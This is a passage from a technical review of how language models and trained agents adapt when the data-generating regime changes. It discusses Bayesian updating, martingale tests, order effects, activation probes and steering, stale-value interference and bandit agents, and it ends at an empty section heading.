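A simpler explanation is that the model recalls the earlier regimes. After the first few blocks, both are familiar, and an observer only has to identify which one is back. If the alternative to a mean of 300 is known to be a mean of 700, a single observation of 700 raises the probability of a switch to 75% instead of 43%, and the observer has no new mean or spread to estimate. A test could introduce an unfamiliar mean after several switches. A model that has learned to expect change in general should adapt quickly to that mean too, while one that only recalls old regimes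 should be about as slow as it was at the first switch.

### Curved paths through the activations

Sarfati and colleagues also recorded the model's activations for sources with different means and spreads. As the mean rose from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed, the average activation traced a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Changing the spread with the mean fixed produced another curve. Researchers call smooth shapes like these *manifolds*. Other models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families had similar manifolds. After the switch, the activations moved from the region for a mean of 300 to the region for 700 through states that corresponded to a wide spread.

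The direction that represents "a higher mean" changes along a curve, so the researchers fitted a family of linear probes, with one weight vector for each of nine means from 300 to 700. The probes identified the correct mean 87% of the time after the first layer and 99% after the last, compared with 11% for random guessing. The high score after the first layer suggests that a single round of attention had gathered most of the information.

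The weight vectors changed gradually from one mean to the next, and a vector for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. The researchers use the term *linear field probes* for a family of probes that are each accurate only locally.

The curvature also affects attempts to edit the forecast. The usual way to steer a model is to subtract the average activation for one condition from the average for another and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. In the last layer, adding half the difference between the 700 and 300 averages moved the forecast's mean from 300 to 500, as intended, but made the forecast much too wide. Following the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. Similarly, steering along a straight path between two probe vectors distorted the forecast,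 while steering along a path through the whole family of probe vectors preserved its spread, at least for means between 300 and 500.

A straight path could have avoided this distortion if the network had stored exact log-probabilities in a linear way. Averaging the log-probabilities of two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same spread, then rescaling, gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and that same spread. The straight path may have failed because the model gives very unlikely numbers more probability than a true normal distribution does, which would make the average too wide.

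Sarfati and colleagues call these states posteriors, but their experiments vary only the mean and spread of the forecast. As with the KT estimator, the same forecast can come with different degrees of certainty. Here, the standard error of the estimated mean is about 10 after 100 numbers and about 3 after 1,000. To say that the activations hold a posterior, we would need to know that they distinguish these cases. Steering in the last layer, like Emneby and colleagues' edits, shows control over only the next forecast.

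### Forecasting models in changing traffic

Some pretrained models specialise in numerical forecasts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three of them on two standard sets of traffic speeds. Traffic switches abruptly between free flow and congestion. The forecasts' average error was about 3 miles per hour across all the data, but it reached 11 during transitions between the two states. The models' 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the true speed nine times out of ten, contained it as little as 55% of the time during transitions. This was not visible in the overall figures because most of the data came from free-flowing traffic.

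Speeds during a transition cluster around two values, so a good forecast should have two peaks. After a single 700, for example, the change-aware observer's forecast has one peak near 300 and another near 700. The mean of that forecast, 471, lies between the peaks and is a poor guess at the next number.

A simple baseline that sampled from each sensor's past speeds covered transitions better than any of the three models but was far less accurate overall. Its predictions always allow for both regimes, so they never give the observed speed a very low probability, but they are also never very precise.

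Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have low coverage during transitions. If congestion has a 2% chance of starting in the next time step, the forecaster can leave it out of a 90% prediction interval, which will then miss every time congestion does start. Low coverage is more clearly a failure when earlier speeds were already falling. Supplying the date of a change, as *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* did, avoids this problem, but the start of a traffic jam is rarely known in advance.

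### When a new value replaces an old one

Many changes in a prompt are stated explicitly, as when a user changes a delivery address or a patient's chart gains a new blood pressure reading. The latest value is correct and earlier values should have no weight, so the model doesn't need to infer anything from noisy data. The difficulty is keeping the earlier values from interfering with recall of the latest one. Psychologists use the term *proactive interference* for earlier learning that disrupts the recall of something newer.

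*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025; not the pair who wrote the traffic study) tested models on lists of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed in with updates to the others. The models then had to report the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. At low and moderate loads, most errors were values that the prompt had already replaced. At high loads, models also began to return values that had never appeared.

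Length alone doesn't explain the decline. Another test kept the text the same length and varied only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% with 46.

Instructions to ignore earlier updates barely helped. An instruction to forget all previous updates to a category made errors cluster on the values just before it. In another test, the models had to give the answer's position before retrieving it. They correctly placed it at the end of the list, but their retrieval did not improve. This is evidence that they interpreted the task correctly but failed to select the right value.

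Wang and Sun did improve accuracy by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user announced a new list. With this artificial boundary, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate after 150 updates as it normally was after 30 to 45. However, the boundary reduces the influence of everything before it, which would include old facts that are still true.

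Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists of this kind and asked for either the first value or the latest. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value stayed near its maximum up to 50 values and was still 25% at 300. All 39 models did better overall on the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually find the newer one easier.

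Out of a maximum score of about 188 for the latest value, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 170, GPT-5 reached 99, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 1, even though Llama-3.2-1B adapted quickly to the switch in Sarfati and colleagues' number streams. It scored 126 on the first value, so its low score doesn't reflect a general inability to do the task. Following a change in a stream of numbers evidently doesn't require the ability to pick out one current value among many old ones. A model forecasting random numbers can pool many recent examples, and a few old ones do little harm, but it must find the one right answer when asked for the current value.

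A single obsolete value in the prompt can cause an error. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 74 questions with prompts of four statements each. When the latest fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models tested answered every question correctly. When the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors across the two models, the model gave the obsolete value. However, some of the facts are odd, such as the official language of Japan changing from "France" to "Malaysia". Models might handle sensible updates differently.

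### The current value is present but not selected

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have encoded the update. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in open models in *When Context Changes*. They built dialogues in which a user changes preferences for meals, music or learning styles, then trained a linear probe to predict the current preference from the final layer's activations at the point where the model answers.

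When the model answered with an old preference, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3–6% with shuffled labels. The dialogue also contained the old preferences, so the probe had to distinguish the current value from others that had been mentioned. Its scores were only about 7% lower on these errors than on correct answers. In most of these cases, the models had encoded the current preference but answered with the old one.

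Guo and colleagues trace the problem to attention. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher in failed prompts than in successful ones, after adjusting for length. To test whether this caused the errors, they made successful versions of 120 failed prompts by renaming the earlier assignments so that they no longer competed with the current one. They then copied components from the successful runs into the failed ones. Replacing the keys of the old values restored 49% of the difference between the scores of the current and old answers, while replacing the current value's key made the error worse. The old values were matching the question too strongly, which drew attention away from the current value.

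Softmax attention makes this competition harder as updates accumulate. Suppose the current value's match score exceeds that of each of k old values by Δ. If the model copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight, it picks the current one with probability

1 / (1 + k e^(−Δ)).

With Δ = 2, the formula gives 88% for one old value, 51% for seven and 10% for 63. The current value hasn't changed, but the old ones together come to outweigh it. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the formula gives an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, which resembles the decline that Wang and Sun measured. Guo and colleagues also show that a more recent position doesn't guarantee a higher match score, so the model can't rely on recency to pick out the current value.

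A model can return to an old value when later text mentions it, even if the mention adds no evidence. Guo and colleagues took a sentence that explicitly described an old preference as out of date and moved it closer to the question. Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. The text after an update also affects whether the model keeps it. When the researchers corrected the attention key at the update in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, this fixed 93% of failures if the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% if the rest of the dialogue came in between.

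Finally, they raised the attention scores of current values and lowered those of old ones when the model answered. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 42% to 89%, and every answer that had been correct stayed correct. A plain reminder of the current value raised accuracy to only 65%, although reminders worked better than the attention edit in Qwen and Mistral models. The edit requires a program to identify the current value beforehand, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause of the errors than as a practical remedy.

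### What stronger models still get wrong

The strongest models can now handle simple replacements. When a single variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints changed along the way. The models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and none of the failures were choices based on old constraints; the answers were either unusable or missing. GPT-5's middling score in Chattaraj and Raj's test came from a harder version of the task, with 46 categories at once.

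A much harder test used logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots. Some operations were cancelled or applied only to a test copy, and the model had to say what one slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on 9 others. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents.

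Guo and colleagues present this as the same kind of failure, since the wrong answers named items that had been in the slot earlier. But after hundreds of moves among 16 slots, nearly every item has been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would name an earlier item. The errors look more like slips in a long calculation. In one example, Opus correctly traced an item back through 210 moves and then misread the next one. A complete trace has roughly 280 moves, so an average of one slip per 190 moves would be enough to reduce accuracy to 9 in 40. In a small follow-up with four logs, Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt included an accurate list of what each slot held 512 operations before the end.

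## Do language models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In their model of pretraining, each document has a hidden *concept*, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model that produces the text. Biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a language model has to infer the concept from the beginning. A prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities calls for the same inference, and the forecast averages over the possible concepts:

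P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

Xie and colleagues prove that a model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The language model reproduces the distribution of its pretraining data exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is among those in the pretraining data.
- A special token separates the examples, and no concept makes this token much more likely than another does.
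- Each example starts in roughly the way that text after a separator starts in pretraining.
- Under the right concept, no prompt is impossible.

Each example must also carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the misleading evidence it brings. Every new example brings some, because ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

The theorem's result follows largely from its first assumption, since by the log-loss argument a model that fits its training distribution exactly must make Bayesian forecasts. The theorem covers only the most probable answer, so the model's probabilities could still be wrong. It also assumes that one concept lies behind the whole prompt, which excludes regime changes.

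### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the claim without having to know a model's prior. If a Bayesian treats the observations Z₁, Z₂, … as exchangeable, then for every k ≥ 1

P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

The expected next prediction equals the present one, which makes the forecasts a *martingale*. For example, an observer with a uniform prior on a coin's bias who has seen three heads in four flips gives heads a probability of 4/6. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by the observer's current probabilities of a head and a tail, is 4/6.

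Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. The generated results add no new information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the estimate of how well it works.

In the main experiment, the prompt contained 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. Each model continued the sequence many times, for 25 or 100 flips, and Falck and colleagues compared the drift in these continuations with the range expected from an exact Bayesian. They ran similar tests with normally distributed numbers and with short patient records written in words. The models ranged from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to GPT-4.

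With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common with 100 flips. All the models except GPT-3.5 failed the reported test with normally distributed data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the natural-language test. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence because, as Falck and colleagues themselves point out, a longer continuation gives the model more chances to drift off the task. If the chance of drifting is 1% at each step, the chance of drifting at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

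### What a failure rules out

A model that fails the test isn't a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable. It could still be a Bayesian who expects the coin to change, since such a Bayesian also fails the test and a list of flips doesn't rule out a change. For example, if the magician has two coins and the hazard rate is 0.05, then after a long run of heads the exact filter gives heads a probability of 0.76 on the next flip but only 0.60 on the tenth flip from now, because she may have swapped coins by then.

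Passing the test doesn't show that a model ignores order, either. Gupta and colleagues' discounted counts shrink by a factor γ before each new flip, which gives the latest flip far more weight than the first. Yet the resulting forecasts are a martingale for any γ. If the counts are 3 for heads and 1 for tails and γ is 0.5, the forecast for heads is 0.75. It moves to 0.83 after a head or 0.50 after a tail, and these average to 0.75 when weighted by the forecast probabilities of a head and a tail.

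A more direct check is to show the same flips in two orders. Both sequences below have two heads and two tails.

| Predictor | Forecast of heads after H, H, T, T | Forecast of heads after T, T, H, H |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who assumes one coin throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian who assumes a hazard rate of 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Discounted counts, γ = 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discounted counts, γ = 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

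The discount factors come from Gupta and colleagues' fits to Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, and each count starts at one. The order of the flips affects three of the four predictors, including one that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

This defence of the models has limits. After 50 flips with a steady proportion of heads, an observer who can learn the hazard rate should think a change unlikely. Willems's prior, for instance, puts the chance of a change at 1% per step by then, which allows only a slow drift. If any prior is allowed, the defence also applies to every sequence model, because a model's next-symbol forecasts define a probability distribution over whole sequences, and conditioning that distribution on the past is Bayes' rule. To learn something about language models, one would have to estimate a model's prior on one kind of sequence, such as coins that change, and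 then use it to predict the drift on another.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test and measure how much accuracy the failure costs. When order carries no information, they show that

average gap for a single order = gap of the forecast averaged over orders + cost of order effects,

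where a gap is the extra log loss relative to the exact Bayesian forecast. In the table above, if the coin really is the same throughout, the exact forecast is 0.50. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60 average to 0.50, so the whole gap is an order effect, and it costs 0.03 bits. Forecasts of 0.19 and 0.81 cost 0.34 bits.

After 256 flips, the gap was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are for forecasts mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast, which keeps every probability above zero. In a regression task, where the 7B model continued a list of number pairs, the gap on the next digit fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100.

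A predictor can forget a great deal and still have gaps this small. For a coin with a moderate bias, discounted counts also have a gap of about 0.020 bits, even though their effective window is only about 16 flips and an exact Bayesian would use all 256. So the result shows that Qwen forecasts stable coins well, but it can't show that Qwen weighs old and new flips equally.

Chlon and colleagues also compared Qwen with predictors they call non-Bayesian. Qwen's forecasts were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies, mainly when there was little data. Their other supposedly non-Bayesian predictor, which adds one to each count, is exact Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior.

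Order effects also appear outside coin flips. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models estimated an unknown function from a few observed points. Changing the order of the points could change the final estimate, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for this task, reaches the same result in any order.

### A wrong prior or wrong updating?

A model's forecast can differ from the Bayesian one because the model starts with the wrong prior or because it updates wrongly. Gupta and colleagues tried to separate the two. They asked for a single coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. They then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands heads. This had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was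 0% or 100%.

Example flips had more effect than the statement. As few as three noticeably improved the forecasts, though even after 100 the forecasts did not fully match the coin's probabilities. Size made no clear difference among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Poor priors could explain errors in the first few flips, but not those that remain after 100. If a model's prior favours heads at 70% and carries as much weight as ten flips, and the coin lands heads 20% of the time, exact updating would bring the forecast to 25% after 100 flips. Discounting removes the prior even faster. With a γ of 0.47, only 2% of the prior's weight is left after five flips, so any later error must have another cause.

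The fitted discount factors, including 0.33 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.88 for Phi-2, also suggest that the models' updating departs from Bayes' rule. But they come from the sequence in which the coin's bias changed, so discounting older evidence was partly the right response. The same fit on a stable coin would better test whether the models forget too much.

The choice of formula also limits which biases a fit can detect. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) restricts γ to at most 1, so a fit can detect forgetting but not extra weight on early evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) avoids this with a memory parameter that can be positive, for extra weight on recent evidence, or negative, for extra weight on early evidence.

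Some errors fit neither a wrong prior nor forgetting. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and asked them to predict the next flip each time. Smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often gave forecasts near 0 or 1 for coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time. A prior spread smoothly over all biases wouldn't keep the average forecast more extreme than the observed frequency for long, and forgetting earlier flips wouldn't make it more extreme at all.

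The wording of the question may explain part of this. If someone asks for a prediction and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, "heads" is the best answer every time. A model trained to give good answers could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" without misjudging the coin. The format also mattered, since smaller models gave visibly different forecasts when all the flips came in a single message.

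*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the weight of the prior directly. A model first gives probabilities for the possible answers to a question, and then a user or a software tool suggests one of them. The paper describes the new probabilities as

log P(answer | suggestion) = w × log P(answer) + bonus + constant,

where only the suggested answer gets the bonus. If a source's mistakes are unrelated to the true answer, Bayes' rule requires w = 1, so the odds between two other answers should stay the same. On arithmetic questions, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. Odds of 9 to 1 between two answers that nobody suggested would therefore shrink to somewhere between 1.6 to 1 and 4.2 to 1. That would be reasonable only if the wrong suggestion held some clue, for example because mistakes tend to be close to the truth. The models also kept more of their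 prior after a suggestion from a user than after the same value from a tool.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use Bayes' rule to predict how examples in a prompt combine with edits to a model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prompt with up to 128 answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say certain statements. They also steered the model by adding a multiple, m, of the difference between its average activations on persona-matching and non-matching answers.

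In log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum of the prior and the evidence. Their model adds a term for steering:

log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + c·N^(1−α).

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples, and a, c and α are fitted constants. The persona becomes more likely than not when the sum passes zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a·m)/c]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of b = −6, c = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of a persona-matching answer reaches 50% after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts the number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. The change in behaviour can look sudden. Without steering, the probability is 5% after 9 examples, 27% after 25 and 73% after 49.

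The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar when the model had to learn permuted sentiment labels for sentences.

It is less clear how much of this is specific to Bayesian inference. Steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, as a fixed piece of extra evidence would, so the two are indistinguishable in the formula. The model's last step also turns a sum of contributions into probabilities, which makes additive effects on log-odds less surprising. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than it describes single answers. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, stopped following the formula at large strengths, and had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

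If all the examples were independent evidence about a fixed persona, the exponent α would be 0, and each example would add the same amount to the log-odds. With α = 0.5, the first example adds 1 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Forgetting could cause this decline, as could treating similar examples as partly redundant. An observer who expects the persona to change would also eventually stop gaining confidence, because a nonzero hazard rate limits the odds. Since every example in a prompt came from the same persona, the data can't distinguish these explanations. A prompt that switched persona halfway could, because the exact filter would need only a few contrary examples to favor the new persona, however many had come before.

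### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

If ordinary training leaves a model updating its beliefs poorly, further training might correct the problem. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The 624 possible users differed in their preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

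An exact Bayesian with a uniform prior over users chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models barely improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Human participants went from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three models further in two ways. One set of training conversations contained the user's true choice in every round, and the other contained the Bayesian's recommendations, including its mistakes. They also tested the models on hotel recommendations and shopping for real products, without training them on either task. The table gives accuracy in the final round.

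| Task and model | No extra training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
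| Shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on a Bayesian teacher's choices worked better than training on the user's true choices, even though the Bayesian teacher is often wrong. In the first round, nobody could work out the user's true choice from the evidence, so it is partly noise as a training signal. The Bayesian teacher's choice depends only on evidence the model has also seen. By the log-loss argument, training on true choices should lead to the same forecasts with unlimited data, so the advantage probably comes from learning faster from a limited set of conversations.

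The transfer to shopping is the best evidence that the models learned something general, because no one has written down the exact Bayesian solution for that task. However, it shows only which options the models choose, not what probabilities they assign. On flights, the retrained models agreed with the Bayesian model about 80% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on flight choices by 500 real people. The original models started well, because most people like cheap flights, but only the retrained ones improved over the rounds.

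Every simulated user kept the same preferences for all five rounds, so the Bayesian that the models imitated assumes that users never change. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, trained only on unchanging sources, recovered slowly when a source changed. Models trained on the simulated users may likewise be slow to adapt when a user's preferences change. A simple remedy to try would be to include users with changing preferences in the training conversations and add a hazard rate to the Bayesian.

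### Stated beliefs and implied ones

A researcher can ask a model for its belief instead of inferring it from the model's predictions, but the two methods don't always agree. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate the user's preferences, such as the preference for price, on a scale from 1 to 5, then fed the ratings to the exact Bayesian's decision procedure. This generally led to better recommendations than asking the models for recommendations directly, so part of the models' difficulty was in using what they could already report.

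Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap. In one task, a model saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. The prediction should follow from the model's beliefs about the type by Bayesian model averaging. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but did not reliably predict ratings better. Predictions sometimes improved when the model was told to assume the type it had judged most likely. Some error relative to the Bayesian reference was unavoidable, because the prompt gave only each type's average ratings while the reference used the full distributions.

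Comparing stated probabilities with choices takes more care. A doctor who puts the chance of an illness at 70% but doesn't order treatment is consistent if treatment is worthwhile only above 80%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the threshold. It assumes that one hidden number per case determines both the stated probability and the chance of each action, and that the chance of acting rises steadily with that number. These assumptions fit the choices well. However, they could also fit a language model that always overstated its probabilities, because the estimated threshold would be higher too. A good fit shows that stated probabilities and actions follow the same ranking of cases, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are right or that they change as Bayes' rule requires.

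The scoring rule described in a prompt can also change which probability a model should report. In one prompt, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tells the model that its score will depend on the absolute difference between its stated probability and the outcome. If the model believes that an event has a 70% chance and states a probability q, its expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1. To minimize that loss, it should therefore report 100%. With a squared difference or log loss, the best report would be 70%.

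As with the KT estimator's forecasts earlier, equal stated probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a design that can reveal such differences. A model receives a record of a coin's flips, then 8, 16 or 32 new flips, and forecasts the next one. In most versions, 25% or 75% of the new flips are heads. Suppose one record has one head and one tail, another has 50 of each, and 16 new flips contain 12 heads. The KT estimator then moves from 0.50 to 0.71 in the first case but only to 0.53 in the second. Discounted counts with a γ of 0.47 would give almost the same forecast in both cases, because after 16 new flips either record has almost no weight.

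## How do agents adapt when rewards or rules change?

A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of its forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The standard test problem is the *bandit*, named after slot machines. At each step the agent uses a rule, called its *policy*, to choose one of several arms, then receives a random reward. It soon gets evidence if the arm it is using gets worse, but it gets no evidence that an abandoned arm has improved until it tries that arm again.

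### When to retry a bad arm

Suppose an arm switches between a good and a bad state with probability 0.02 per step, and the agent has just found out that it is bad. While the agent uses other arms, no evidence about this one arrives. Only the first step of the exact filter applies, the one that allows for a change. After n steps, the probability that the arm is good is

½(1 − 0.96ⁿ).

| Steps since the agent last tried the arm | Probability that it is good |
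|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.49 |

An agent that rules out change keeps this probability at zero and never goes back.

Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Suppose the doubtful arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 when good and 0.2 when bad, while a second arm's probability of giving the same reward is always 0.5. After 25 steps, the doubtful arm has an expected reward of 0.39, so trying it gives up 0.11 on average. An agent that maximizes only its next expected reward would never gain by trying the doubtful arm, because the probability that the arm is good stays below one half, the point at which the two arms are equal.

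But the pull also gives the agent information. A win raises the probability that the arm is good from 0.32 to 0.65, which makes it the better choice, while a loss lowers it to 0.11. Even a crude plan that returns to the steady arm after a loss and stays with the doubtful one for four more steps after a win earns more on average than leaving the doubtful arm alone. A Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore try the arm again. Because the arms can change, the agent always has a reason to check, whereas with fixed arms it could explore less and less as it learned.

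### Dynamic regret

*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with a policy that always pulls the arm that is best at that moment. Over T steps, it is

Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where r*ₜ is the expected reward of the best arm at step t and rₜ is the expected reward of the arm the agent pulled. Ordinary regret uses the best single arm for the whole period instead.

Ordinary and dynamic regret can differ when the best arm changes. Suppose two arms give a reward with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and these probabilities swap after trial 50 of 100. An agent that always pulls the same arm expects 50 rewards, whichever arm it chooses, so its ordinary regret is zero. Always pulling the current best arm would earn an expected 80 rewards, so the agent's dynamic regret is 30.

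An agent that chooses at random would also average 50 rewards, so the total doesn't distinguish it from a stuck agent. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their input without changing their weights. It argues that average reward and success on new tasks don't establish that an agent adapts, and that researchers should also report how fast it recovers after a shift and how much out-of-date context misleads it.

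### Beliefs in trained agents

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent to increase its rewards. When training covers many sampled tasks, an argument like the one for log loss suggests that the best agent is Bayes-optimal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

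Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the network's internal states matched those of the optimal agent. For a bandit that gives a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal agent only needs to store the number of wins and losses on each arm. They fitted a map from the network's states to the optimal agent's states for the same histories. They measured how closely the mapped states matched the optimal agent's actual states, and whether the optimal agent behaved like the network when it used the mapped states. They then repeated the test in the other direction. If both maps work, each system can simulate the other.

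The network's states could be mapped to equivalent states of the optimal agent, but the reverse was not always possible, probably because the network stored more information than it needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the optimal agent in the same state, but they could put the network in two different states. A map from the optimal agent's states to the network's cannot send that one state to both.

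In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the optimal ones, probably because a large random network keeps a trace of all its past inputs. Comparing behaviour is therefore more informative than comparing states. Each arm's reward probability stayed the same throughout an episode, so these results don't cover regime change.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with arms that switch at random between two states, as in the example above. The optimal agent's belief then consists of one probability per arm. They compared an ordinary agent with one whose policy received only the output of a separate module, which was trained only to predict the next observation and reward. Both agents came close to the optimal reward, but the ordinary agent's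 internal states matched the optimal agent's belief less well.

In these bandits, the mismatch did not visibly hurt performance. It may have mattered in a harder task, where a tiger hides behind one of two doors and moves from time to time. The agent can open a door, for a reward of 10 or a penalty of 100, or listen for the tiger, for a penalty of 1. When the sounds were least reliable, only the agent with the predictive module came close to the optimal reward. Kuo and colleagues then tested the agents trained in that setting, where the sounds were right 70% of the time, on a version where they were right 80% of the time. The average return was −15.9 with the module and −25.6 without it. But the ordinary agent had done worse in the original setting too, so its lower return may come from learning the first task poorly rather than from a separate difficulty with new ones.

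A network can learn to predict rewards without representing the exact belief in full. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict future reward, but not to choose actions, in simulations of experiments on mice. In one task, an odour came before a drop of liquid, which was missing on 10% of trials, and an exact belief assigned a probability to each of 25 hidden states. In networks with 50 units, a linear map from the activations recovered 67% of the variation in these beliefs, compared with 41% before training. Networks with only two units predicted reward just as accurately, although much less of the belief could be decoded from them.

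In another of their tasks, a random draw every five trials decided whether rewards would be small or large, and the network had to infer this hidden regime from the rewards themselves. After a few trials, its activity settled into one of two states, depending on the regime. Its errors in predicting reward were nearly identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs. However, some untrained networks with a fitted output layer also predicted reward well, and a probe could recover the beliefs from their activity. The most reliable difference between trained and untrained networks was how their activity changed over time, such as how long a trace of the odour lasted compared with a trace of the reward.

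### A transformer that restarts

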